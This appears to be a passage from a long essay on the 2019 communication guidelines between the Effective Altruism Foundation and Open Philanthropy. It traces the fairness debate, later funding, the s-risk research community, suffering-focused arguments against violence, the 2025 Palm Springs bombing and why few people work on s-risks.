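Knutsson (2019) reproduces his questions to Open Philanthropy. He asked whether the grant had depended on EAF writing or distributing guidelines, and whether Beckstead had influenced what EAF wrote and, if so, whether he had done so as part of his job. A communications officer answered that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to its grant page. Knutsson then asked whether Open Philanthropy had ever, without saying so publicly, required or encouraged a grantee not to write favourably about the idea that the future will be bad overall. He got the same answer.

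According to Knutsson (2019), Torges said first that he could not share further information and then that EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Knutsson summarises all these replies instead of quoting them, because neither organisation told him whether he could share them. He also wrote to Beckstead on 2 January 2020 and had seen no reply by the end of the month.

None of this shows that the answer to any of his questions is yes, since organisations decline to discuss grants for many reasons. But if the grant had no such condition, the two organisations could easily have said so, and both had emphasised their openness.

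The grant page's remarks about careful communication show that the way EAF wrote mattered to the decision. It is still unknown whether Open Philanthropy required the guidelines or merely found them reassuring.

EAF gave its own account in December. It said that people working on existential risk and people working on s-risks had collaborated very little until 2018, despite similar philosophical views and a common interest in AI, and that its research had received less attention than it could have as a result. EAF had spent four years trying to change this. In response to feedback it sought from other effective altruists, it had moved from public moral advocacy towards research on preventing s-risks, which it considered more urgent anyway. It also felt responsible for making sure that anyone its writings persuaded to prioritise s-risks would share its commitment to cooperation and its opposition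 to violence.

EAF was also open about hoping to interest funders. Its use of the grant as an example is the best public support for Knutsson's impression that the guidelines helped bring in the money. It does not show that the grant was conditional, since a charity can adopt a policy in the hope that a funder will like it.

EAF listed its handling of the guidelines among its mistakes of the year. It said it had not sought feedback systematically enough, which left some people in its network dissatisfied, and should have published the full text sooner. It had originally planned only a general account in its year-end update. EAF said it was publishing both documents because community members had asked for transparency. Knutsson's essay probably contributed to the decision, though EAF did not mention him.

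### Whether the exchange was fair

After publication, other people could compare the two sets of requests. One reader had thought that EAF made a one-sided concession in return for grants, but learning of Beckstead's guidelines made the arrangement look like a pretty good deal to them. The reader wondered whether Beckstead's guidelines had existed when the criticism began. EAF answered that it had sent out both sets at the same time, and the date on Beckstead's document supports this.

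The reader soon had doubts again, however. Classical utilitarians already think that vast suffering would be terrible, so they give up little by mentioning s-risks. Suffering-focused authors were supposed to emphasise moral uncertainty, cite arguments against their own values, and soften the framing of their arguments against other people's values, all of which weakened the case for what they believed.

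The reader also asked whether Beckstead's guidelines mentioned negative utilitarianism, the Asymmetry or similar theories. They mention none of these, though Beckstead links to an essay on the case for suffering-focused ethics.

EAF made four points in reply:

- Both documents ask authors to mention moral uncertainty and points that matter to the other group, while representing their own views honestly.
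- Balanced arguments are more convincing to effective altruists. EAF's recent workshops and shared drafts had attracted a lot of engagement, unlike its earlier writing on suffering-focused ethics.
- Most of the people EAF had consulted were in favour.
- The arrangement was worth trying, and EAF would reassess it at the end of 2020, with the option of changing or even abandoning it.

The second point is the most persuasive, but it applies mainly to authors who write for effective altruists. EAF conceded that the effect on other audiences was less clear, and academic philosophers like Knutsson write for other audiences. The first point overstates how similar the documents are, because only EAF asks authors to include the best arguments against their own position. The third point is hard to reconcile with EAF's admission that it had not sought feedback systematically enough.

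The reader accepted that the exchange might be fair after all, and asked what the guidelines would still allow. EAF said it seemed fine to argue that effective altruists should work on priorities other than extinction risk. It was more doubtful about advocacy of voluntary human extinction, which might inspire riskier writing, and said a lot would depend on the framing. EAF was apparently more permissive in practice than its guidelines suggest.

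#### The standards of moral trade

The reader's objection shows that people on the suffering-focused side could reasonably disagree about whether they had gained. But EAF did not necessarily make a bad deal, because unequal sacrifices are normal in a moral trade, especially when a small group bargains with a large one.

Suppose that the guidelines lead 1,000 more people to take s-risks seriously and 50 fewer to adopt suffering-focused values. If one person of the second kind is worth c people of the first kind, the net gain is

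1,000 − 50c

which is positive as long as c is below 20. Someone who mainly wants more research on s-risks will probably have a low c and welcome the deal. Someone who thinks that lasting progress depends on changing people's values will have a high one. The reader saw this too, and suggested having two organisations, one to work on s-risks and one to promote suffering-focused views. The Center for Reducing Suffering has since taken on much of the second role.

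Knutsson recalls, without being sure of the details, that Gloor and MacAskill had earlier discussed a compromise on the values themselves, in which effective altruists would treat suffering as two or three times as important as happiness. He doesn't know whether they agreed on anything, and he thinks nobody should make such agreements behind the scenes. The suffering-focused side would have gained very little from this compromise, because even at an exchange rate of three, anyone who expects more than three times as much happiness as suffering still considers survival good. Guidelines about what to write at least let everyone keep their own exchange rate.

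The reader's objection also raises Ord's problem of counterfactual trust, since people who already cared about s-risks might have written about them without a deal. Knutsson's own evidence supports EAF on this point. He complains that a Centre for Effective Altruism course syllabus listed seven texts on the far future and existential risk, none of them by pessimists such as David Benatar or Clark Wolf. In his experience, reading lists from these circles regularly left out competing views. If he is right, authors who cared about suffering in principle had not been writing about it much, so a promise to do so had some value.

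Factual trust was harder to establish while both documents were private. After December 2019, anyone could compare a new book on longtermism with Beckstead's requests. But most of the requests on both sides are only to "consider" something or to do it where appropriate, so it would be hard to prove that anyone had not followed them.

The exchange looks worst to people who never agreed to it. EAF could decide what its own staff would write, but it had no authority over independent philosophers. Vollmer and colleagues nonetheless told members of the wider suffering-focused community that their actions would affect how far the other side reciprocated. A philosopher who kept publishing as before could therefore seem to be undermining a deal he had never joined, while most of the benefits went to EAF. Readers were also affected, since they could not take into account an agreement they didn't know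 about. Publication fixed this for readers but did little for philosophers like Knutsson.

### What became of the guidelines

In its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, the Center on Long-Term Risk said it had postponed EAF's reassessment by a few months and still intended to evaluate the guidelines' effects. A year later, in *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, it said it had talked to staff at Open Philanthropy and extended its commitment "until at least the end of 2022". It had not completed the full evaluation or given the matter as many resources as it wanted, so it planned a more thorough effort for 2022. It gave no findings about whether authors on either side had followed the guidelines or whether the discussion had become more balanced.

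The extension is mixed evidence about the role of money. The Center consulted its funder before deciding, which suggests that it still saw the guidelines as part of that relationship. But the new commitment ran well past the two years that the 2019 grant covered, so that grant alone can't explain it, though the hope of another might.

How much the guidelines held people back is hard to measure, because nobody can count the essays that authors decided not to write. They did not prevent DiGiovanni's 2021 critique of the case for reducing extinction risk, which the Center on Long-Term Risk, EAF's successor, lists among the output of its fellows and grantees. The critique is close to what Knutsson expected the guidelines to suppress, but it includes the kind of caveats they recommend. One essay can't settle the matter, but this one suggests that the Center cared more about how people wrote on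 the subject than about stopping them from doing so.

The thorough review planned for 2022 may never have happened. The Center on Long-Term Risk admitted in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) that it lacked the capacity to review all its policies systematically, though this may refer only to internal ones. It was still careful in how it communicated about s-risks, which it said limited its means of outreach. It planned to look into reaching more people within effective altruism because it expected that the s-risk community would not grow any faster otherwise.

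It is unclear whether the guidelines are still in force. The latest known commitment was for 2022 and left open what would happen afterwards. Vollmer, whom EAF's guidelines named as a person to consult and as the contact for reports of violence, left the Center in June 2020 but joined its board at the end of 2021. EAF's closure in 2025 need not have ended the commitment, since the Center had extended it in its own name. Beckstead's guidelines had no end date.

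## Collaboration, funding and trust, 2018 to 2026

CLR's reviews of the guidelines gave no findings about their effects, so the evidence on whether the two communities grew closer is indirect, such as attendance at each other's workshops, funding between them, and how each side wrote about the other's concerns. Most of the figures come from the suffering-focused side, which had an interest in showing that its new approach was working.

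### From advocacy to research

In its plans for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation described FRI as a "research and advocacy project". It planned five to nine full-time posts for FRI and a budget of about CHF 318,000, a third of the foundation's total. It listed a report on tranquilism, a suffering-focused theory of well-being, among FRI's notable work of 2017, and moral philosophy came first in the list of research topics for 2018.

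Two years later, most of the research agenda concerned conflict between AI systems and ways to prevent it. EAF had moved population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of new lives, to a list of topics it considered very important but outside the agenda's scope. EAF described this move away from public moral advocacy in its review of 2019 and encouraged others who cared about s-risks to make it too.

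EAF's claim that the two sides collaborated little until 2018 is probably true of research, but EAF was already raising money for the other camp. It ran Raising for Effective Giving, which asks professional poker players to donate to charity. The project had raised over $300,000 through partnerships with the two largest online poker sites, and much of this went to AI safety work at MIRI and FHI. In 2018 it raised about $5.2 million, and roughly 34% of that, or $1.75 million, went to longtermist charities. EAF didn't report how much of the $1.75 million paid for s-risk work. Even so, the kind of practical cooperation Tomasik had recommended began before anyone wrote the guidelines.

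### Workshops and joint research

EAF held three research workshops on s-risks from AI in 2019. Junior researchers met in Berlin for two days in March, and a more mixed group met near London for three days in November. The May workshop, "Preventing disvalue from AI", brought together 21 AI safety and strategy researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area for two and a half days. They came from leading institutes and companies, including DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and FHI. They rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and the logistics 4.5, and judged attending to be about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done.

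EAF calculated that last figure as a weighted geometric mean, which limits the influence of very enthusiastic answers. If one participant says 1 and another says 16, the geometric mean with equal weights is √(1 × 16) = 4, while the ordinary average is 8.5. But the answers are still opinions given to a host by guests who had chosen to spend two and a half days on the subject, and nobody can check how well they would have used the time elsewhere. EAF also said that its earlier workshops had led several researchers to do more work relevant to s-risks. This would be better evidence if EAF had named the researchers or listed what they produced.

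The guest list is more informative than the ratings because it shows that researchers from the centre of the existential-risk community accepted an invitation from an organisation whose work Open Philanthropy viewed with some ambivalence. The workshop took place two months before Beckstead finished his guidelines, so the guidelines probably had little influence on it. More likely, both came out of the same effort to build contacts.

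Members of the two camps also wrote together. In 2019, EAF listed among its research a working paper by MacAskill and Shulman, who had both endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, with Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and Aron Vallinder. The five argued that altruists have reason to act on decision theories like Oesterheld's even if they think those theories are probably wrong. This was a safe subject for a joint project because people who disagree completely about suffering can still agree about decision theory.

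### Separate organisations for research and values

EAF moved its headquarters from Berlin to London at the end of 2019, partly to work more closely with researchers there and in Oxford. It also decided to drop both of its public names, because it had come to see "Foundational Research Institute" as too grandiose and people confused "Effective Altruism Foundation" with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2020 it chose the name Center on Long-Term Risk, which would suit an organisation focused on either extinction risk or suffering risk.

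The Center for Reducing Suffering appeared the same year and took a different direction. In September 2020, Baumann, one of its founders, introduced it on the Effective Altruism Forum as a new longtermist organisation that studies how best to reduce severe suffering for all sentient beings. Much of what it has published since is moral philosophy, including a collection of essays by Teo Ajantaival on how lives can be worth living if nothing has positive value in itself. In Sentience Institute's *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on global priorities research* (2021), Baumann called capacity building "the most important thing right now". By capacity building he meant building a stable community and learning more about how to reduce suffering, with little concern for results in the next year.

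This division probably helped both organisations. CLR did not have to defend a theory of value when it talked to AI companies about malicious models, and CRS could defend such theories without putting CLR's research partnerships at risk. The two stayed in contact. Baumann's most popular post on the Forum, written with David Althaus, who was then at CLR, was about reducing the long-term danger from malevolent leaders. The post may have done well because people in both camps worry about such leaders.

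The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) later went through a difficult period. Jesse Clifton, the main author of its technical research agenda, stepped down as executive director in January 2025. According to CLR, Tristan Cook then became managing director and Mia Taylor research director, but Taylor left that August. Niels Warncke now leads the empirical research. Departures in 2024 and 2025 also forced CLR to neglect much of its community building. It still held its fifth summer research fellowship, which attracted a record number of applications, but accepted only four fellows to mentor them well and keep its standards high.

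CLR planned to hire a community coordinator in 2026, partly to work with community members who have connections at AI companies. In 2019, its main route to influence was the existential-risk community. It now has a more direct route, because OpenAI and Anthropic are doing follow-up research on emergent misalignment. CLR may therefore depend less on the goodwill that the guidelines were meant to secure.

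### Funding after the 2019 grant

In an October 2026 update, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) names Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and Community Foundation Ireland among its institutional donors. The first two are major funders of existential-risk work. The update gives no amounts or dates for these donations, so it is unclear whether the million dollars of 2019 began steady funding or was the peak. CLR's unpublished research on spitefulness in AI systems also received grants from the Foresight Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which supports research on cooperation between AI systems.

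Its other published figures give a rough idea of the scale:

| Period | Staff and programmes | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for 2018 | 14–19 posts across EAF, of which 5–9 at FRI | CHF 954,000 in total, CHF 318,000 for FRI |
| 2019 | Six grants from the EAF Fund | $221,306 granted, about $600,000 unspent |
| Plans for 2020 | 7.4 posts across EAF | $994,000 |
| 2023 | Not given | Much smaller budget than in 2022, because of a funding shortfall |
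| Plans for 2026 | Three to five new posts | $400,000 sought from donors |

EAF's budget for 2020 was close to its budget for 2018, since the Swiss franc and the dollar had about the same value at the time, but it paid for about half as many people. EAF explained that it had lost its free office space and that London was much more expensive than Berlin. It had also handed its community-building work in German-speaking countries to others, and its research on wild animals had become part of a separate organisation.

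The EAF Fund's unspent money shows that funding was not always the main constraint on s-risk work. At the end of 2019, the fund held nearly three times as much as it had granted, partly because EAF had failed to hire an analyst to assess grants. EAF itself had 15 months of reserves. If funders' distrust had been the main obstacle, the fund would more likely have lacked money for good projects.

By 2023, the situation had reversed, and CLR attributed its smaller budget to a funding shortfall. The shortfall is weak evidence that donors had lost confidence in CLR or in work on s-risks, because many organisations in effective altruism had to cut back at the time. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 had removed one of the movement's largest sources of money.

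### What existential-risk authors did in return

EAF expected Beckstead's guidelines to make s-risks more prominent in popular writing about the long-term future. In December 2019, it cited the 80,000 Hours job board and edits to an introductory article called "The Long-Term Future" as early signs of this. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), on which EAF had given input, counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) has a chapter on whether the future will be good or bad, and is optimistic on balance. 80,000 Hours has since published an article on s-risks as a problem that readers might work on.

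All of this fits what Beckstead asked for, but his guidelines may not have caused it. Bostrom's definition of existential risk had included permanent dystopias since 2002, so Ord would probably have discussed them anyway. Any longtermist who argues for survival also has to say why the future will be good, as Greaves and MacAskill did in 2021. And a discussion of dystopia doesn't have to cover s-risks, since a future can fall far short of its potential without containing much suffering. Separating the effect of the guidelines from the effect of EAF's workshops and visits would require comparing what the endorsers wrote before and after 2019 with the work of similar authors who never saw the guidelines.

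Other existential-risk organisations have given s-risk researchers a platform. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, interviewed Baumann for the podcast episode *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*. He discussed what s-risks are, whether artificial minds could suffer, and whether reducing suffering is hopelessly difficult.

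People focused on s-risks have made the more visible effort to cooperate. A researcher on artificial sentience wrote in an online discussion that they seem almost unanimous in calling for cooperation, and that people focused on extinction had written less about it. The researcher acknowledged that this might only reflect what they had read. Beckstead's guidelines are an important counterexample, though people outside the organisations involved couldn't read them before December 2019. The imbalance would not be surprising, because the s-risk group is smaller and needs the larger group's money, colleagues and tolerance, while the larger group can manage without it.

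Another participant in the same discussion, who had moved from worrying about the rights of artificial minds to more conventional work on existential risk, asked whether the two camps might become hostile factions. They imagined a choice between two AI systems. The first is 90% safe against an AI that kills everyone, and it reduces the suffering of artificial minds by 30%. The second is only 75% safe but reduces that suffering by 70%. Let V be the value of a future in which humanity survives, apart from artificial suffering, and let S be how bad that suffering would be if nobody reduced it. If extinction is worth 0, the two systems are worth

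0.9 × (V − 0.7S) and 0.75 × (V − 0.3S)

The second is better if S is more than about 37% of V. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally could therefore choose either system, depending on how much artificial suffering they expect. Another reply in the discussion made the more general point that people who disagree about priorities often also disagree about the facts, and that further research could bring them closer together.

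### The search for common ground

The researcher had cited Baumann's *Common ground for longtermists* (2020) as an example of this goodwill. Baumann worried that people who discuss only their disagreements overlook what they could achieve together. He therefore set aside the question of how valuable it is to prevent extinction and asked what longtermists of every kind want for the future if humanity survives.

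He proposed four shared priorities. The first is better values, since nearly all longtermists in effective altruism think that animals and future individuals matter, which few people outside the movement take for granted. The second is compromise instead of conflict, because war between great powers would make both extinction and mass suffering more likely. The third is careful reflection before people deploy powerful technologies or settle space. The fourth is political systems that prevent a malevolent dictator from taking permanent control. He added that efforts to prevent extinction are not "uncooperative", because many value systems share that goal.

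Agreement that a project is good doesn't mean that either side will pay for it, however. Suppose two donors each have one unit of money, and three projects are available:

| Project | Value to a donor focused on survival | Value to a donor focused on suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | 10 | 0 |
| Common ground | 7 | 7 |
| Preventing s-risks | 2 | 10 |

If each donor funds a favourite project, the first gets 10 + 2 = 12 and the second gets 0 + 10 = 10. If both fund the common ground, each gets 14. But each donor gains 3 by switching back to the favourite, whatever the other does. Funding the common ground is therefore often another prisoner's dilemma, and it requires the same trust as any other moral trade. Donors can do without that trust only if the shared project is also each side's first choice, as AI governance may be for some people.

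Ajantaival (2025) used Althaus and Gloor's image of the future as a lottery in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, written for the Center for Reducing Suffering. He argued that people may disagree about whether to buy more tickets, but everybody benefits if the tickets they already hold become better. He recommended working on risk factors that contribute to many kinds of disaster, such as fanaticism, escalating conflict and a lack of concern for other beings. Borrowing an analogy from Baumann, he compared this to a doctor recommending exercise without knowing which disease it will prevent. He expected the worst outcomes where several risk factors coincide and worsen one another, so he thought it better to keep all of them fairly low than to eliminate one.

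Ajantaival limited his claims about common ground to "non-extinctionist" ways of reducing s-risks. Without this restriction, the claims would be false, since someone who wants humanity to survive would never accept a measure that prevented future suffering by causing human extinction. Ajantaival is a suffering-focused author, and six years after the guidelines he evidently still thought it worth ruling such measures out.

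### Arguments against violence

Center for Reducing Suffering writers have also responded directly to the charge that their views favour killing. Knutsson, who had attacked EAF's guidelines in 2019, wrote the most accessible response with Magnus Vinding, *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (2024). It argues that the charge of favouring world destruction fits far fewer views than critics claim. For example, someone can believe that nothing has positive value and also that destroying anything is wrong. Being destroyed may also be bad for the victims, in which case ending suffering peacefully is better than destroying the world.

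Knutsson and Vinding make a similar argument about individual deaths. Even a strict negative utilitarian has reason to want people to stay alive if those people prevent more suffering than they experience or cause. The happiness a person would lose by dying can also matter under suffering-focused views that recognise positive well-being. Knutsson and Vinding concede that some suffering-focused views may imply more readily than others that death is the lesser evil, but point out that people of many moral views accept this in cases such as an agonising terminal illness.

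Knutsson and Vinding's introduction is unlikely to reassure a reader whose main worry is indifference to extinction. To explain their view of value, they ask readers to picture empty space, which they describe as "unproblematic, flawless, and peaceful". Someone who holds this view can still oppose every act of violence, but has less reason to fund work that prevents extinction, such as asteroid surveys. Knutsson and Vinding also discuss world destruction openly, although EAF had asked authors not to draw attention to that option. Their approach seems better for a beginners' text, because anybody who looks up negative utilitarianism will soon find Smart's ruler and deserves to read a reply.

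In an essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Ajantaival gives a longer list of reasons against the "absurd acts", such as unprovoked violence, that critics say his kind of view would recommend. Some of his reasons come from theories that don't judge acts by outcomes alone, including virtue ethics, deontology and social contract theory. Consequentialists can instead count a violation as bad in itself, or conclude that people cause less suffering when they follow firm rules against violence. Knutsson's earlier objection to Hare also applies to this last reason, since the violent act would still count as right whenever it really did minimise suffering.

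The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics* adds the practical argument that it would be self-defeating to try to help others by violating principles almost everybody holds, such as respect for life and personal autonomy. Vinding's *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* goes further by recommending that people actively help others as well as avoid serious wrongs.

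These texts are good evidence that the main suffering-focused organisations reject violence for several independent reasons. But they can only persuade people who read them, and EAF had feared people who would pick up the pessimism second-hand.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. *Fringe theories, a friend's death and massive explosives* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) describes a website whose author announced the attack and declared the goal of "sterilizing this planet of the disease of life". The author cited negative utilitarianism among other ideas. When the article was published, the FBI had not confirmed who wrote the website, but later analyses attribute it to the bomber.

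Three ideas overlap in his writings. Antinatalists believe it is wrong to have children. Pro-mortalists believe it is best for sentient beings to die as soon as possible. Efilists, who take their name from "life" spelled backwards, want all sentient life to end. Baumgartner (2025), in *Killing for Nothing*, classifies the bomber as a pro-mortalist, which is what he called himself. Pozzoli (2025), in *Murder of the Universe?*, considers him an efilist who used the two terms interchangeably, and says nobody had previously linked efilism to violent extremism.

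Pozzoli, Baumgartner and the Los Angeles Times mention no connection between the bomber and effective altruism, CLR or CRS. He could still have read their work, since none of the three sources was investigating that question. But his known influences came from elsewhere. According to The Intercept (2025), he directed readers to an efilist YouTuber, who denounced the bombing the next day, and to the writings of a man who had carried out a school shooting.

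On the surface, he fits EAF's description of a dangerous person. He thought that life was bad, took that belief very seriously, and acted on it against almost everybody else's values. The bombing makes it harder to dismiss EAF's fear as far-fetched. However, it is unclear how much philosophy influenced his decision. In an audio recording that accompanied the website, the speaker said he was angry that he existed and that nobody had asked for his consent. The website also mentioned the recent death of a close friend. Brian Levin, who studies extremism, saw a hopeless, unstable and suicidal young man who found a justification for his despair in an obscure ideology.

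Pozzoli emphasises that the bomber wanted an audience. In the recording, the bomber said he wanted to get people's attention, and he imitated the way earlier attackers had presented themselves. Attacking one clinic could not noticeably reduce the world's suffering, and it was nothing like sabotaging efforts to prevent human extinction. The attack looks more like a bid for notoriety than the result of a calculation about expected suffering.

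The case gives little guidance on how authors should write. EAF's guidelines had no influence over efilist videos, though less pessimistic writing might leave fewer ideas for such people to find. The bomber also complained at length that social media platforms were censoring efilism, so attempts to suppress the ideas may have added to his grievance. Open condemnation of violence didn't stop him either. Levin noted that the antinatalist movement the bomber linked to condemns violence, and an efilist forum on Reddit, since banned, had rules against violent speech. But Pozzoli reports that several prominent efilists had justified violence, played down its effects or called for it. A community in which some leaders excuse violence discourages it much less clearly than EAF and Beckstead did, since both ruled it out.

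EAF had also predicted that violence by someone associated with suffering-focused ethics would damage the reputation of everyone who holds such views. Some coverage of the bombing fits this prediction. Futurism traced pro-mortalism to negative utilitarianism, which it wrongly described as the principle of limiting suffering "while maximizing pleasure". There is no clear sign that s-risk organisations lost money or research partners because of the bombing, and CLR did not mention it in its review of 2025.

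### Why so few people work on s-risks

In 2019, EAF advised 13 people on careers in the field and sent its first research newsletter to about 70 researchers. It ended the year with a team of six in London. In 2025, CLR planned to add a handful of posts. Mistrust between the camps is one possible explanation for the field's small size, but there are at least three others, and several probably apply at once.

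An invented example shows how mistrust could limit the number of people working on s-risks. Suppose that 30% of 1,000 longtermists hold values or beliefs that would make s-risks a priority, that 30% of those think anybody can do something useful about s-risks, and that 30% of those are willing to work on such speculative questions. That leaves 27 people. If mistrust deters half of them, the field has 13 or 14 members. Removing all mistrust would double the field, but it would still include under 3% of the 1,000 longtermists.

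The best evidence that mistrust mattered is that EAF itself blamed the division for the limited attention its research had received, and that Open Philanthropy admitted its ambivalence. Social pressure may matter too. The participant who had moved to conventional existential-risk work admitted that doing so is a good way to win colleagues and avoid looking like a crank at parties, and that such incentives may have played a small part in the change. But if mistrust were the main cause, the field should have grown quickly once major funders and AI companies became involved, and it grew slowly. This evidence is inconclusive because CLR remained cautious about outreach and lost several staff members for reasons it didn't give.

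**Uncommon values.** According to Ajantaival, many of those who give s-risks the highest priority probably do so because they think nothing could make up for certain kinds of suffering. This is a minority view in effective altruism, and some people avoid the field because they associate it with that view. In 2019, EAF told donors that they could have reason to support the work without sharing this view if they thought s-risks fairly likely compared with very good futures, or considered the work neglected and reasonably tractable. They would also need some confidence in EAF's choice of projects, for instance because they thought transformative AI had at least a 5–10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Uncommon values therefore better explain why few people make s-risks their only priority than why so few work on them at all.

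Researchers in the field also doubt that reducing s-risks is tractable. Ajantaival warns against acting too early, because increasing s-risks could be the worst thing anyone ever does. He also gives two reasons not to give up: players of complex games can identify good strategies without predicting how a game will end, and people can try to avoid foreseeable situations that would lock in the conditions for later suffering. The comparison with games is only partly convincing, because players can learn from whether they won, while people who try to prevent suffering in the distant future will never get that feedback.

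**Speculative subject matter.** Ajantaival also says that s-risk work doesn't match the goals that usually motivate people. Most people prefer tasks that are concrete, measurable and possible to finish, but someone who prevents an s-risk may have nothing to show for it. He recommends working towards positive intermediate goals, such as stronger norms of cooperation. Preventing extinction has many of the same drawbacks, yet it attracts far more people. Pandemics and nuclear weapons are familiar dangers that threaten people's own families, whereas the victims of an s-risk would mostly be strangers who don't exist yet, and many might be minds that people aren't sure can suffer.

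Doubts about tractability and the speculative subject matter seem to have limited the field's growth more than mistrust has, at least since 2019. They deter even people who have no objection to suffering-focused ethics, and communication guidelines cannot remove them. They also make mistrust more damaging, because a small field produces few results that could change a sceptic's mind.

The number of people who identify with the field is also a poor measure of how much relevant work is done. In 2017, EAF expected some of FRI's researchers to leave and continue their work at universities, and hoped FRI would become a network connecting them. Researchers who study cooperation between AI systems, or who try to stop models from becoming malicious, may reduce s-risks without using the term or sharing the values that led others to work on them.
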